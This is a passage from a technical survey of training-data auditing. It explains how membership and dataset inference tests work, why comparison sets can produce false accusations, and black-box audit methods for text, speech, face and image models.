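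Maini and colleagues give an example with 50,000 training records and 900 noise features. The average gain is 900σ² and the standard deviation is about 6,700σ², so d is about 0.13. They report a success rate of 0.526 for the single-record test, but their formula, Φ(√(D/(2N))), is for the AUC and gives 0.538. They may instead have calculated the accuracy of the best single threshold, Φ(½ × √(D/N)), which is 0.527. The discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion, because all three figures are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For the group test, z is 21.2 and the theoretical error rate is about 10⁻²⁶.

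The training-set size cancels out only because the owner tests the whole training set. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed what happens when the owner reveals only part of it, which is more realistic for private data. If the owner reveals n of the N records, z becomes √(nD/(2N)). In the example above, this is 3.0 for 1,000 records and 0.3 for 10. Maini and colleagues' proof places the threshold halfway between the results expected with and without use, so an auditor using it would accuse an innocent developer 7% of the time with 1,000 records and 44% with 10. The auditor could instead fix the false positive rate at 1%, but would then detect real use 75% of the time with 1,000 records and 2% with 10.

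Szyller and colleagues also question whether D can be large in a useful model. If the informative features are weak, too many noise features overwhelm them. Under their assumptions, a classifier with 1,000 noise features is at most 62% accurate, while one with 10 can reach 99.9%. But with 10 noise features and 50,000 training records, the halfway threshold has a false positive rate of 31% even when the owner tests 10,000 records. This objection depends on the informative features being weak, which Maini and colleagues do not assume.

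A novelist is in a much weaker position than the owner in the theorem, because her books are a tiny part of a language model's training data. Her position depends on how many records she has and on the model's size relative to all its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found a similar dependence in real language models. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, a training set nine times larger lowered the F1 score of a loss-threshold test from 0.96 to 0.55, where a coin flip scores 0.5.

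The paper also fits a curve to results from smaller models. The curve implies that the loss test does no better than guessing on an average record if a model is trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current language models are. This doesn't rule out a group audit, because the curve's estimates are accurate only to within one or two percentage points. They can't distinguish 0.50 from 0.52, and pooling depends on differences of that size.

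### Learning the source

In the theorem, the suspect and comparison records come from the same distribution, so they differ only in that the model trained on the suspect records. Real sources also differ from one another, and a model can learn those differences. This is how the arXiv papers became more probable even though Banaei and colleagues never inserted them.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe the effect with a mixture model. The training data is a blend of many sources, each with its own distribution of records:

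training distribution = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + αₙDₙ

The weights α are the sources' shares of the data and add up to 1. For the source in question, let α be its share, P its distribution and Q the distribution of everything else. The auditor corrects the scores of fresh records from P with a reference model. With enough records, the average score approaches

T = average over P of log(probability under the target / probability under the reference)

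Kandpal and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the target reproduces the training distribution exactly and the reference reproduces Q. Their Proposition 1 gives limits for T:

log α + KL(P‖Q) < T ≤ α × χ²(P‖Q)

KL and χ² are two measures of how much P differs from Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible records x

χ²(P‖Q) = (sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all possible records x) − 1

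In the ideal case, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 + α(P/Q − 1). Since log(1 + t) is never more than t, the ratio's logarithm averages at most αχ². The ratio is also always greater than αP/Q, so its logarithm averages more than log α + KL(P‖Q). Both bounds rise with the source's share of the data and with its difference from the rest.

Suppose every record is a passage either in dialect or in standard English. One novelist supplied 1% of the training data, and 80% of her passages are in dialect. The rest comes from a single source representing everyone else, with dialect in 10% of its passages. The target then gives dialect a probability of 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.107, while the reference gives it 0.1. A dialect passage scores log(0.107/0.1) = 0.068, and a standard one scores log(0.893/0.9) = −0.008. The average score of the novelist's passages is therefore 0.8 × 0.068 + 0.2 ×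 (−0.008) = 0.053.

| Novelist's share of the data | Her passages in dialect | T (nats per passage) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.053 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.408 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.001 |
| Any | 10% | 0 |

With ten times the share of the data, she is nearly eight times as detectable. If she writes dialect only twice as often as everyone else, T is close to zero, and if she writes it equally often, she cannot be detected from any number of passages. The upper limit for the first row is 0.054, very close to the true value. The lower limit, −3.2, is uninformative. It is useful only for very distinctive records, such as long texts in which many small differences add up. If each record contained ten independent passages, KL would be 13.6 and T would be at least 9.0.

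In this ideal case, T is exactly zero for a source that the developer left out, so any positive value would prove that the developer used it. A real reference model differs from the target for many other reasons, so T must exceed what those differences alone would produce. For a novelist who supplied a millionth of the data, the upper limit in the first example would be about 0.000005 nats per passage, which is far too small to detect. The mechanism is therefore more promising for a model that was *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on a smaller, specialised dataset with a limited number of sources.

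Kandpal and colleagues' results on such models fit this explanation. As fine-tuning continued, the loss on fresh records kept falling for users whose other records were in the training data, but rose for users who had contributed nothing. The models were overfitting to the users' distributions, and the audit became more accurate as the gap widened. Their test also treats a user's records as independent, although they acknowledge that emails in the same thread may not be, so it needs the same care with correlated records.

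### Evidence from hospital notes

The clinical study by Jagannatha and colleagues found that averaging the loss by patient leaked more than averaging it by admission. If pooling is responsible, the gap should be larger where patient groups contain many more notes than the smaller groups, and the study's data support this. MIMIC-III has about 57,000 admissions for 46,000 patients, so most patients have few admissions to combine. The records from UMass Memorial Health Care had no admission data, so the study used single notes as the smaller group. Those patients averaged about 20 notes, and the gap was larger.

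The patient-level results were probably weaker because the study used the model's mean training loss as its threshold. With more notes per patient, members' average losses cluster around that mean, but about half still lie above it. The test would therefore miss roughly half the members however many notes it pooled. A threshold between the typical losses of members and non-members would avoid this. The researchers suggest that their group test may have been too simple.

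They also sorted patients by how rare their combination of diagnoses was. In most of the models trained for more than one pass without added privacy protection, patients with rarer combinations were easier to detect. This fits Proposition 1, since these patients' notes differ more from everyone else's. But the test used the exact notes from the training data, so the result may instead come from the models memorising unusual passages.

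## Choosing the comparison data

A group audit treats a higher average score in the suspect set than in the comparison set as evidence of training. This works only if the two sets are alike in every other way that affects the score. For Bartz's debut, the ideal comparison set would be pages that could have appeared in the novel but that no developer has had. Hardly anyone has such pages, and a poor substitute can lead an auditor to accuse a developer who never used the book.

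### Exchangeability

The two sets are *exchangeable* if, supposing the model trained on neither, swapping records between them would leave the joint distribution of their scores unchanged. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, build their audit on this condition. Under it, the observed division of the records into two sets is no more likely than any other division into groups of the same sizes. The auditor can therefore reassign the records to the two groups at random B times and calculate

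p = (1 + number of reassignments with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the model trained on neither set, p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or be independent, but the units the auditor reassigns must be exchangeable. If paragraphs from the same book resemble each other, the auditor has to reassign whole books.

In the previous section's example, the suspect records score 0.1 standard deviations higher only because they are easier to predict. This shift is barely noticeable for single records, with an AUC of 0.53. The table shows how noticeable it becomes when records are pooled and the model has trained on neither set.

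| Records on each side | Expected z | p-value at that z | How often a test at the 5% level wrongly reports training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | about 10⁻¹² | nearly always |

A p-value of a trillionth rules out chance, but not a difference in difficulty.

Niu and colleagues also prove that the mismatch raises the false positive rate by at most δ. Here δ is the largest difference between any event's probability under the actual distribution of all the scores and its probability under an exchangeable distribution. This limit can be weak, because δ describes all the scores jointly and grows with the number of records. In the example with 1,000 records on each side, δ must be at least 0.67, the difference between 72% and 5%.

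### Tests that detected dates instead of training

The WikiMIA benchmark uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. Min-K% Prob, a score based on the least probable tokens in a text, reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested what the score was detecting in the Pythia models, which were trained on the training split of the Pile, a public text collection. The researchers kept the recent pages but replaced the supposed members with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation split, which Pythia had never trained on. The AUC was still 0.7, but it was close to 0.5 when they compared Wikipedia text from the training and validation splits, so the score had been separating older text from newer text.

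*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with five tests and Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. On matched splits of the Pile, no test exceeded an AUC of 0.6 except on code from GitHub. On Wikipedia articles, the best test scored 0.579 with the largest model. When the researchers replaced the unseen articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, that test's AUC rose to 0.796.

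Part of the reason is that the later articles share less wording with the training data. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the matched unseen articles also occur in the training data, compared with 13.9% in the later articles. An auditor can introduce this difference by accident when removing familiar-looking passages from the comparison set to make sure it is unseen. When Duan and colleagues kept only unseen texts with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUC of the plain loss on medical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. An auditor who filters the comparison set this way should therefore apply the same filter to the suspect set.

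*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight benchmark datasets with *blind* classifiers, which use only the records and never query a model. Some count words, some search for telltale phrases and others extract dates. On all eight datasets, a blind classifier beat the best published test. The table shows results for six of the datasets, given as true positive rates (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) unless marked as AUC.

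| Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages from before 2017 | Pages from 2023 onwards | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| All arXiv papers up to February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
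| Old books added to Project Gutenberg before February 2019 | Books of the same age added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| English image captions | Captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The comparison with these blind classifiers shows that the published tests could have produced their scores even if the model had not been trained on the data, and a developer accused on the basis of such a score could say so. It doesn't prove that the published tests detect no training, because most of the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples, which many of the published tests do not use. Some researchers make the stronger claim that no comparison set collected after the fact can support a proof of training.

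### Sources of comparison data

**Later publications** are the easiest to find, because a model cannot have trained on text written after its release. They are also the least suitable, as the Wikipedia results show. Books have the same problem. Das and colleagues' word-counting classifier still had an AUC of 0.803 on the books when no author appeared in both its training and test data. If an auditor compared Bartz's debut with novels from after a model's release, new slang and technology alone could produce a difference. In one of four case studies in a recent paper, Niu and colleagues treat books published up to 2021 as likely members and books from 2023 as non-members, so the results cannot show whether a difference comes from training or from the books' age.

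**Records from around the cutoff date** reduce this problem. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) borrowed *regression discontinuity design* from economics, where it is used to compare cases just above and just below a threshold, such as an income limit. They took arXiv papers from the month before a training cutoff as members and papers from the month after as non-members. This removed most of the shift. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a formatting term from a conference with a March 8 deadline. The auditor must also know the cutoff date, and the result covers only a narrow period. A daily newspaper publishes enough around any date to use this design, unlike a novelist who publishes every few years.

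**More records from the same archive** can differ in how they were processed. The Project Gutenberg books in the table were all published between 1850 and 1910, but at some point the site changed a link in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html". Differences like this in the first 1,000 characters produced the blind classifier's 55.1% detection rate. Using only the text of the books, it still detected 16.6%. The captions were harder to tell apart because the benchmark's creators had selected ones that looked alike on average. But the translation software never produced certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, so captions containing them had to be members. Matching two sets on average can leave unusual records easy to identify, and these matter most at low false positive rates.

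**A benchmark's test split** can be an unreliable comparison for its training split. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this comparison using dataset inference on three sizes of OLMo 2. The audit reported training on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and DROP, a reading test, at all three sizes. OLMo 2's developers had trained on neither, so all six results were false positives. The audit also flagged the training questions of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, which the developers had used. Given the six false positives, this correct result may also have come from a difference between the splits.

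Maini and colleagues suggest using **unpublished drafts**, such as the versions of a novelist's chapter that never reached print. The drafts must have the same distribution as the published text and must have stayed private. The first condition is doubtful, because an editor has usually worked on the published version, and polished text may be easier to predict. Drafts also share sentences with the final text, so training on the published chapter would raise the drafts' scores too, which could hide the fact that the model trained on the chapter.

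Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested a case more favourable than drafts. They shuffled a single blogger's posts, divided them into training posts, unseen "suspect" posts and comparison posts, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on the training posts for one pass. Dataset inference wrongly flagged the unseen suspect posts as training data, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took more. A small text classifier could barely tell the suspect and comparison posts apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

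Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to differences in topic and vocabulary between posts. But random assignment makes whole posts exchangeable, so the error probably also comes from counting passages from the same post as independent records. Reassigning whole posts, as Niu and colleagues do with whole documents, should help. But it would not protect a developer from a dishonest claimant, who could supply comparison texts that are harder to predict.

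### Synthetic comparison sets

Zhao and colleagues generate the comparison set from the suspect texts. The auditor cuts the texts into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and divides them into two pools. The auditor then fine-tunes a language model, in their case Meta's Llama 3 8B, on the first pool. Each sequence in the second pool is split in half, and the fine-tuned model writes a new ending for each first half. The real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic endings the comparison set. Both endings in a pair follow the same opening words, so differences between books or posts largely cancel out.

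Simpler ways of generating text left obvious traces. When GPT-4 paraphrased the suspect texts, a small classifier based on the GPT-2 architecture distinguished the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With the new endings, the AUC fell to 0.522. The remaining difference is still enough to make a pooled test give a wrong result, so a second step corrects for it.

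The auditor trains two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones. One uses only the text. The other also uses membership scores from the disputed model. Each classifier gives the probability that an ending is synthetic, and for each pair the auditor calculates

gap = probability for the synthetic ending − probability for the real ending

Suppose the text-only classifier gives 0.53 and 0.49, a gap of 0.04, while the combined classifier gives 0.56 and 0.47, a gap of 0.09. The extra 0.05 comes from the model's scores. If the combined classifier's average gap over many pairs is significantly larger than the text-only classifier's, the auditor concludes that the model was trained on the data.

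Synthetic text tends to be simpler than human writing, so the disputed model may predict it better even if it was trained on neither. A classifier could use this pattern to improve its gap, which would look like evidence of training. Zhao and colleagues therefore restrict the weights on the membership scores to values between 0 and 1, so a score can count only in the direction that training would push it.

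On the blog posts, the method gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not. On 16 parts of the Pile, with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, it classified all 16 training sets and all 16 unseen sets correctly at a threshold of 0.05. When the researchers left out the correction, the audit also flagged unseen data as training data. With the correction, four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used. Even if the tests on the 16 unseen sets were independent, finding no false positives at 0.05 would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 17%.

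The correction also assumes that the text-only classifier detects every difference between real and synthetic text that the disputed model would detect. A large language model is a far better model of language than a two-layer classifier, so its scores could improve the combined classifier even if it was never trained on the suspect text. The restriction on the weights guards against this when the synthetic endings are easier to predict than the real ones, but not when they are harder.

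Zarzecki and colleagues tested the method on four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia. With 2,000 documents from each part, it was right in 12 of 32 cases. It missed all 16 training sets and wrongly flagged unseen posts from the forum Hacker News at every model size. The generator had too little data to imitate the texts well, and the text-only classifier's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.90. With Zhao and colleagues' own synthetic sets, whose generators had trained on much more text, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases. All nine errors were missed training sets. Eight of these were web pages or Stack Exchange posts, which Zhao and colleagues had detected with their model.

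The need for data is a serious obstacle for a novelist. Zhao and colleagues set aside 2,000 sequences of 64 tokens each for the generator to complete, which together are roughly the length of a novel. An author with one book would have nothing left to train the generator on.

### How many comparison records are needed

Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, answer this question for a simple mathematical setting. An algorithm receives n records, each a list of numbers drawn from a multidimensional bell curve, and releases their average with some random noise added. An attacker sees this average and one more record, and has to decide whether the record was among the n. The attacker also has reference records from the same distribution. If the attacker doesn't know how the numbers in a record vary together (their *covariance*),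 any attack even slightly better than guessing needs a number of reference records on the order of

n + n²ρ²

Here ρ² is the error that the noise adds in each dimension, relative to the variance of the data. With 10,000 training records and a ρ of 0.1, the formula gives about a million reference records, 100 times the size of the training set. If the attacker knows the covariance, the requirement falls to the smaller of n and 1/ρ², which is 100 in this example. Both figures leave out constant factors.

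The theorem concerns single records and noisy averages, so it can't be used to calculate how many comparison records a group audit of a language model needs. But it does show that setting a threshold for an existing score takes relatively few comparison records, while learning enough about the data to design the best possible score can take far more. Haghifam and colleagues point out that practical attacks generally use comparison data only to set the threshold, so they may miss training that a better-informed attack would detect.

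Experiments on language models suggest that about 1,000 records can be enough for a group audit if they match the suspect set well. Maini and colleagues needed at most that many sequences for each part of the Pile, and only about 100 for more than half of the parts, although their threshold of 0.1 is lenient. When Niu and colleagues audited medical questions and answers used for fine-tuning, comparison sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 records mostly gave similar results, but changing the mix of records had a clearer effect. With more long answers in the comparison set, the audit identified more members but also produced more false accusations, exceeding its 10% limit when only a tenth of the tested records were members.

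Identifying individual documents takes more comparison data than testing the group as a whole, because each document's p-value comes from its rank among the comparison documents. If an auditor tests 100 documents and wants at most 10% of the accusations to be false on average, the standard procedure requires a p-value of 0.001 or less to flag only one document, which takes at least 999 comparison documents.

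### Checks before the audit

An auditor can find many of these problems before running any suspect record through the disputed model. The check that takes the least work is a blind classifier, trained to tell suspect records from comparison records. The auditor trains it on 80% of the records, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. All passages from one book should stay on the same side of each split, or the classifier can succeed by recognising character names. The classifier should learn grammar and style as well as vocabulary, because it can then find differences that a word count misses. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a classifier of this kind had an AUC of 0.589, while word counting had an AUC of 0.502 on the same texts.

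Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this check on fine-tuned language models in *When Routing Reveals Membership* and confirmed that blind classifiers performed near chance on their training and held-out texts. They had divided the data themselves, an advantage an outside auditor lacks. A high AUC is a reason to reject the comparison set, but an AUC near 0.5 doesn't establish that the set is safe. With 100 test records on each side, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, too large to reveal the shift in the first table. In the blog experiment, the audit gave a false positive with a p-value of 0.002 even though the AUC was only 0.52.

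The auditor can also split the comparison set in two and run the whole audit with one half as the suspect set. Maini and colleagues did this with 500 unseen records in each half and obtained p-values above 0.1 for every part of the Pile. Over many random splits, a test at the 5% level should falsely detect training about 5% of the time. A higher rate suggests a fault in the test, such as treating related passages as independent. This check cannot show whether the suspect set matches the comparison set, because both halves come from the comparison set.

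The auditor can test the match directly by running the audit on a model known not to have trained on the suspect data, such as one trained before the book was published or one whose training data is public. If the audit reports that this model trained on the data, something other than training separates the two sets. Zarzecki and colleagues' results on MMLU and DROP are failures of this kind.

With several such models, an auditor can also calculate a p-value by ranking the disputed model's result among theirs. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains that this controls false positives only if the disputed model is exchangeable with the others, and that the lowest achievable false positive rate with N models is of order 1/N. A p-value of 0.05 would therefore require at least 19 clean models comparable to the disputed one, which few auditors could find.

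A single clean model can still reveal a bad comparison set, but passing the check is weaker evidence if that model is much smaller than the disputed one. In Duan and colleagues' experiment with later Wikipedia articles, the AUC of the reference-model test rose from 0.602 for a model with 160 million parameters to 0.796 for one with 12 billion. On matched articles it rose only from 0.515 to 0.579, so most of the increase came from the difference in dates. A mismatch that hardly affects the result for a small clean model could therefore produce a false positive for a large commercial one.

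## Auditing from outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access can't calculate the model's loss on a page. The auditor has to measure something in the output that training changes, such as a word's position in a list of suggestions or the errors in a transcript.

### Word rankings

A phone keyboard suggests likely next words in order, but doesn't show how probable each one is. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, designed the first group audit for text generators with this kind of output. They tested it on models that predicted the next word of Reddit comments, translated TED talks from English into French, or replied to lines of film dialogue. The audit has five steps:

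1. The auditor collects text from other users and trains ten shadow models to do the same task as the target. Half of these users contribute to the shadow models' training data and half do not.
2. The auditor queries the shadow models with each user's text and notes how highly they rank each word that actually comes next. A rank of 1 means the model considers the word the most likely.
3. For each user, the auditor counts how many ranks fall into each of a fixed set of ranges. This histogram has the same number of entries however much the user wrote.
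4. The auditor trains a classifier to distinguish the histograms of users in the training data from those of other users.
5. The auditor queries the target with the disputed user's text, builds a histogram in the same way and gives it to the classifier.

For example, if the correct translation is "Je t'aime" and the model ranks "Je" 2nd and "t'aime" 213th, the auditor records ranks 2 and 213 in that speaker's histogram.

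Song and Shmatikov trained each target model on text from 300 users and tested the audit on these users and 300 others. When the auditor could see the whole ranking and make unlimited queries, the AUC was 1 for all three tasks. The auditor didn't need to know the developer's training settings, since the AUC was still at least 0.98 when the shadow models used different ones.

The choice of query made a large difference. With one query containing relatively rare words, the AUC was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the task, and with eight it was almost perfect. Fewer than eight randomly chosen queries worked poorly.

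Rare words are more useful because a model has few examples of how people use them. In the Reddit data, the most common 20% of words made up 87% of the training text. The model learned general patterns for these words and gave them almost the same probabilities in trained-on and unseen text. For a rare word, it relied more on the particular sentences it had trained on, so it ranked the word much higher when the same context appeared again. As further evidence, Song and Shmatikov found that disabling some of the network's internal units reduced accuracy more on rare words than on common ones. An auditor testing Bartz's debut should therefore prefer passages with unusual names and terms to stock dialogue.

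An auditor often can't see this signal when the model shows only its top suggestions. Training might move a rare word from 2,000th place to 300th, but the word would still be missing from a list of the top 50. The table gives the AUC for different list lengths.

| Words visible | Reddit comments | Film dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.618 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.648 | 0.660 | 0.973 |
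| 100 | 0.788 | 0.714 | 0.981 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.988 |

Translation is the exception, probably in part because the English sentence narrows the choice of French words. Song and Shmatikov also found that their translation model memorised training text more than their word-prediction model did.

Even when the AUC is above 0.5, the classifier's threshold can be badly wrong. In one test, the auditor had no Reddit data and trained the shadow models on Wikipedia text. With 50 words visible, the AUC was 0.659, but the classifier flagged about 97% of the users who had contributed nothing. With 500 words visible, it flagged about 1% of them and still detected 82% of contributors. In another test, the auditor queried the model with comments that Google's software had translated into Japanese and back. The AUC was 0.858, but the classifier detected only 17% of contributors. An auditor should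 therefore check the threshold on people known to be outside the target's training data.

The main experiments also favoured the auditor. Each user supplied about 1/300 of the training data, the models were small, and the auditor had the exact text the models had trained on. The audit becomes less accurate when thousands of people contribute or when the developer used only some of the tested text, and it fails on a model trained with differential privacy, which limits each person's influence. Today's chatbots train on far more sources and rarely show a ranking of hundreds of words.

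### One person's recordings

A speech recogniser often returns only a transcript, but an auditor who knows what the speaker said can measure the errors. *The Audio Auditor* (Miao, Xue and colleagues, 2019) used this to test whether a recogniser had trained on a person's voice. If the speaker says "Kaffar's" and the transcript reads "calf our's", some letters are missing and others are extra. For each recording, the auditor measures five things: missing characters, extra characters, the similarity in meaning between the two texts, the length of the recording and the speaking speed. The auditor summarises each measurement across all of a person's recordings, using statistics such as the average and the maximum. As in the word-ranking audit, a classifier learns from a shadow model how these summaries differ between people inside and outside the training data.

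The best classifier learned from 500 speakers and was right 78.8% of the time. Its precision was 81.4% and its recall 82.2%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the speakers who had not contributed. In a separate test with nine recordings per person, accuracy was 75.4%. The audit worked much better with recordings the model had trained on than with new ones from the same speakers. With the trained-on recordings, it recognised up to 93.6% of contributors, so a person who has kept the original recordings would do better to use them.

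Accuracy also depended on how closely the shadow model resembled the target. The classifier learned from a shadow model trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. When the target was trained on TED talks, accuracy was at most 66.9%. Accuracy was also lower when the classifier had learned from a different number of recordings per person than the audit used. In audits with five recordings per person, a classifier that had learned from five per person was about 70% accurate, while one that had learned from all available recordings was about 55% accurate. This is probably because some of the summaries, such as totals and maximums, depend on the number of recordings.

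Miao and colleagues also tried the audit on Apple's Siri, using six sets of recordings from one iPhone owner, whom they treated as a contributor, and one set from each of 52 LibriSpeech speakers. They report an accuracy of 89.8%, but a test that called everyone a non-contributor would have been right for 52 of the 58 sets, or 89.7%. The AUC was 0.726, but this may partly reflect differences between an iPhone user's speech and audiobook narration. The researchers also could not confirm that Apple had trained on the owner's recordings.

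### One person's photographs

Many face recognition systems identify people by comparing a new photo with a few stored photos of each authorised person. The developer first trains a network on photos of many other people, teaching it to judge two photos of the same person as similar. Someone's face can therefore be in the training data without being among the stored photos, or the reverse. *FACE-AUDITOR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) audits the training data using only the similarity scores such a system returns.

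The auditor submits a photo of the person together with a chosen set of comparison faces and records the scores. A classifier trained with a shadow model then predicts whether the scores resemble those of people in the training data. The auditor also measures how similar the original images are, without using the disputed system. Like a reference model, this measurement helps account for similarity unrelated to training, since two photos taken in the same light may score as similar on any system, whether or not it trained on that person.

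Accuracy reached 99% on SiameseNet, the simplest of the three network types tested. On another type, RelationNet, adding the image comparison improved accuracy by 72%. Networks that represented faces better were harder to audit. The auditor did not need the same photos the developer had used.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found that unseen records score much like the training records they most resemble, so single-record tests tend to identify clusters of similar records instead of exact ones. In face recognition, one person's photos may form such a cluster, which would help explain why fresh photos can be enough. But the same tendency could lead to a false accusation if the model was trained on photos of a close relative who looks like the claimant. An auditor can check for this by running the test on relatives or lookalikes whose photos were not used to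 train the system.

The same approach works for other kinds of groups. Xu and Li used shadow models to test whether a model was trained on a phone user's photos, a reviewer's texts or a county's data in a census table. Using only the output of the model's final layer, they achieved accuracies of 92% for phone users, 93% for reviewers and 85% for counties. That output includes a score for each possible answer, which many systems don't reveal.

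### Blind Walk: distance to a different label

An image classifier may return only a label, such as "cat". In the paper that introduced dataset inference, Maini and colleagues proposed a test for this case called *Blind Walk*. It estimates the prediction margin, which in their theorem is higher for records the model trained on. Training tends to move the boundary between labels away from the training images, so the model should mislabel one of them only after a larger change to the image.

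The auditor chooses a random pattern of small pixel changes and adds it to an image repeatedly, up to 50 times, until the label changes. The auditor then measures the total change to the image. Repeating this with 30 random patterns gives 30 distances per image.

In the experiments, a company that suspects a rival of copying calculates distances on its own model for images inside and outside the training set, and trains a small network to turn each image's 30 distances into one score. The company then scores private and public images on the rival's model and compares the two groups with a t-test.

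Maini and colleagues compared Blind Walk with *MinGD*, which requires access to the model's weights. It uses gradients to search for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label to each of several others. The table gives p-values for tests with ten private and ten public images. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Suspected model | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD |
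|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| A different type of network trained on the private data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| A network trained on the private data to imitate the company's model | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| A copy of the company's model with further training on public images | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| An imitation trained only on artificial images | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
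| An imitation trained on the model's labels for other images | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| An imitation trained on the model's probabilities for other images | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| An independent model | 0.675 | 1 | 1 | 0.545 |

Neither test flagged the independent model, which was trained on separate data. This is reassuring, but one control model for each collection is too few to show how often the tests would make false accusations. Blind Walk gave inconclusive results for two of the imitations on CIFAR-100. For the one trained on probabilities, the company would have to reveal about 40 private images to reach a p-value of 0.01 with Blind Walk, compared with 20 with MinGD.

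The smallest p-values make the evidence from ten images look stronger than it is. Each one combines the p-values from 100 random draws using a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. For a single draw of ten images on each side, a test that randomly reassigns images between the sides can't give a p-value below 1 in 184,756, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A lower p-value relies on the t-test's assumption that the scores are normally distributed.

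Blind Walk did better than MinGD in most of these comparisons, even though it uses less information. Maini and colleagues suggest that MinGD finds unusual weak spots, where a tiny change fools the model even on an image from its training data. Blind Walk measures the typical distance in many directions, which may be a better guide to how confident the model is about an image.

The main drawback is the number of queries. Testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries, although ten patterns per image, instead of 30, were usually enough. A positive result also doesn't show how the rival obtained the information. In four of the table's rows, the rival never had the private images and learned about them only through the company's model. A company that wants to prove its data was taken would need other evidence to rule this out.

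Blind Walk is of little use to a novelist. It relies on changing an input gradually and on having a fixed set of labels, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways. The novelist would also need her own model to train the scoring network.

### Comparing a chatbot's answers with local models

Chatbots trained on pairs of questions and answers sometimes give nearly the same answers as the training data when asked those questions. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 15,011 pairs of instructions and responses published by the software company Databricks, and counted how many of the model's responses closely matched the dataset's in meaning. Among 2,136 classification tasks, matches rose from 168 before fine-tuning to 869 after. Among 1,506 information retrieval tasks, they rose only from 263 to 290.

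A raw count of matches is weak evidence because some questions have an obvious answer. For example, if Alice's parents have three daughters and the question names the other two, the third must be Alice. Zhou and colleagues use comparison models in place of a comparison set to find out how many matches to expect without training.

The auditor starts with five open models that have not trained on the disputed dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. The auditor then selects the questions for which fine-tuning brought all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's, and asks the disputed chatbot each one three times. A question counts as evidence of training on the dataset if the chatbot's answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned copy's answer than to the original model's for all five pairs. If more than half of the selected questions meet this test, the auditor concludes that the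 chatbot trained on the dataset.

When the researchers used all the questions instead of a selected subset, the method missed every model that had trained on the data, because most questions got similar answers before and after fine-tuning. Preparing the local models took 4 to 18 hours on one graphics processor, but testing a chatbot then took less than half an hour.

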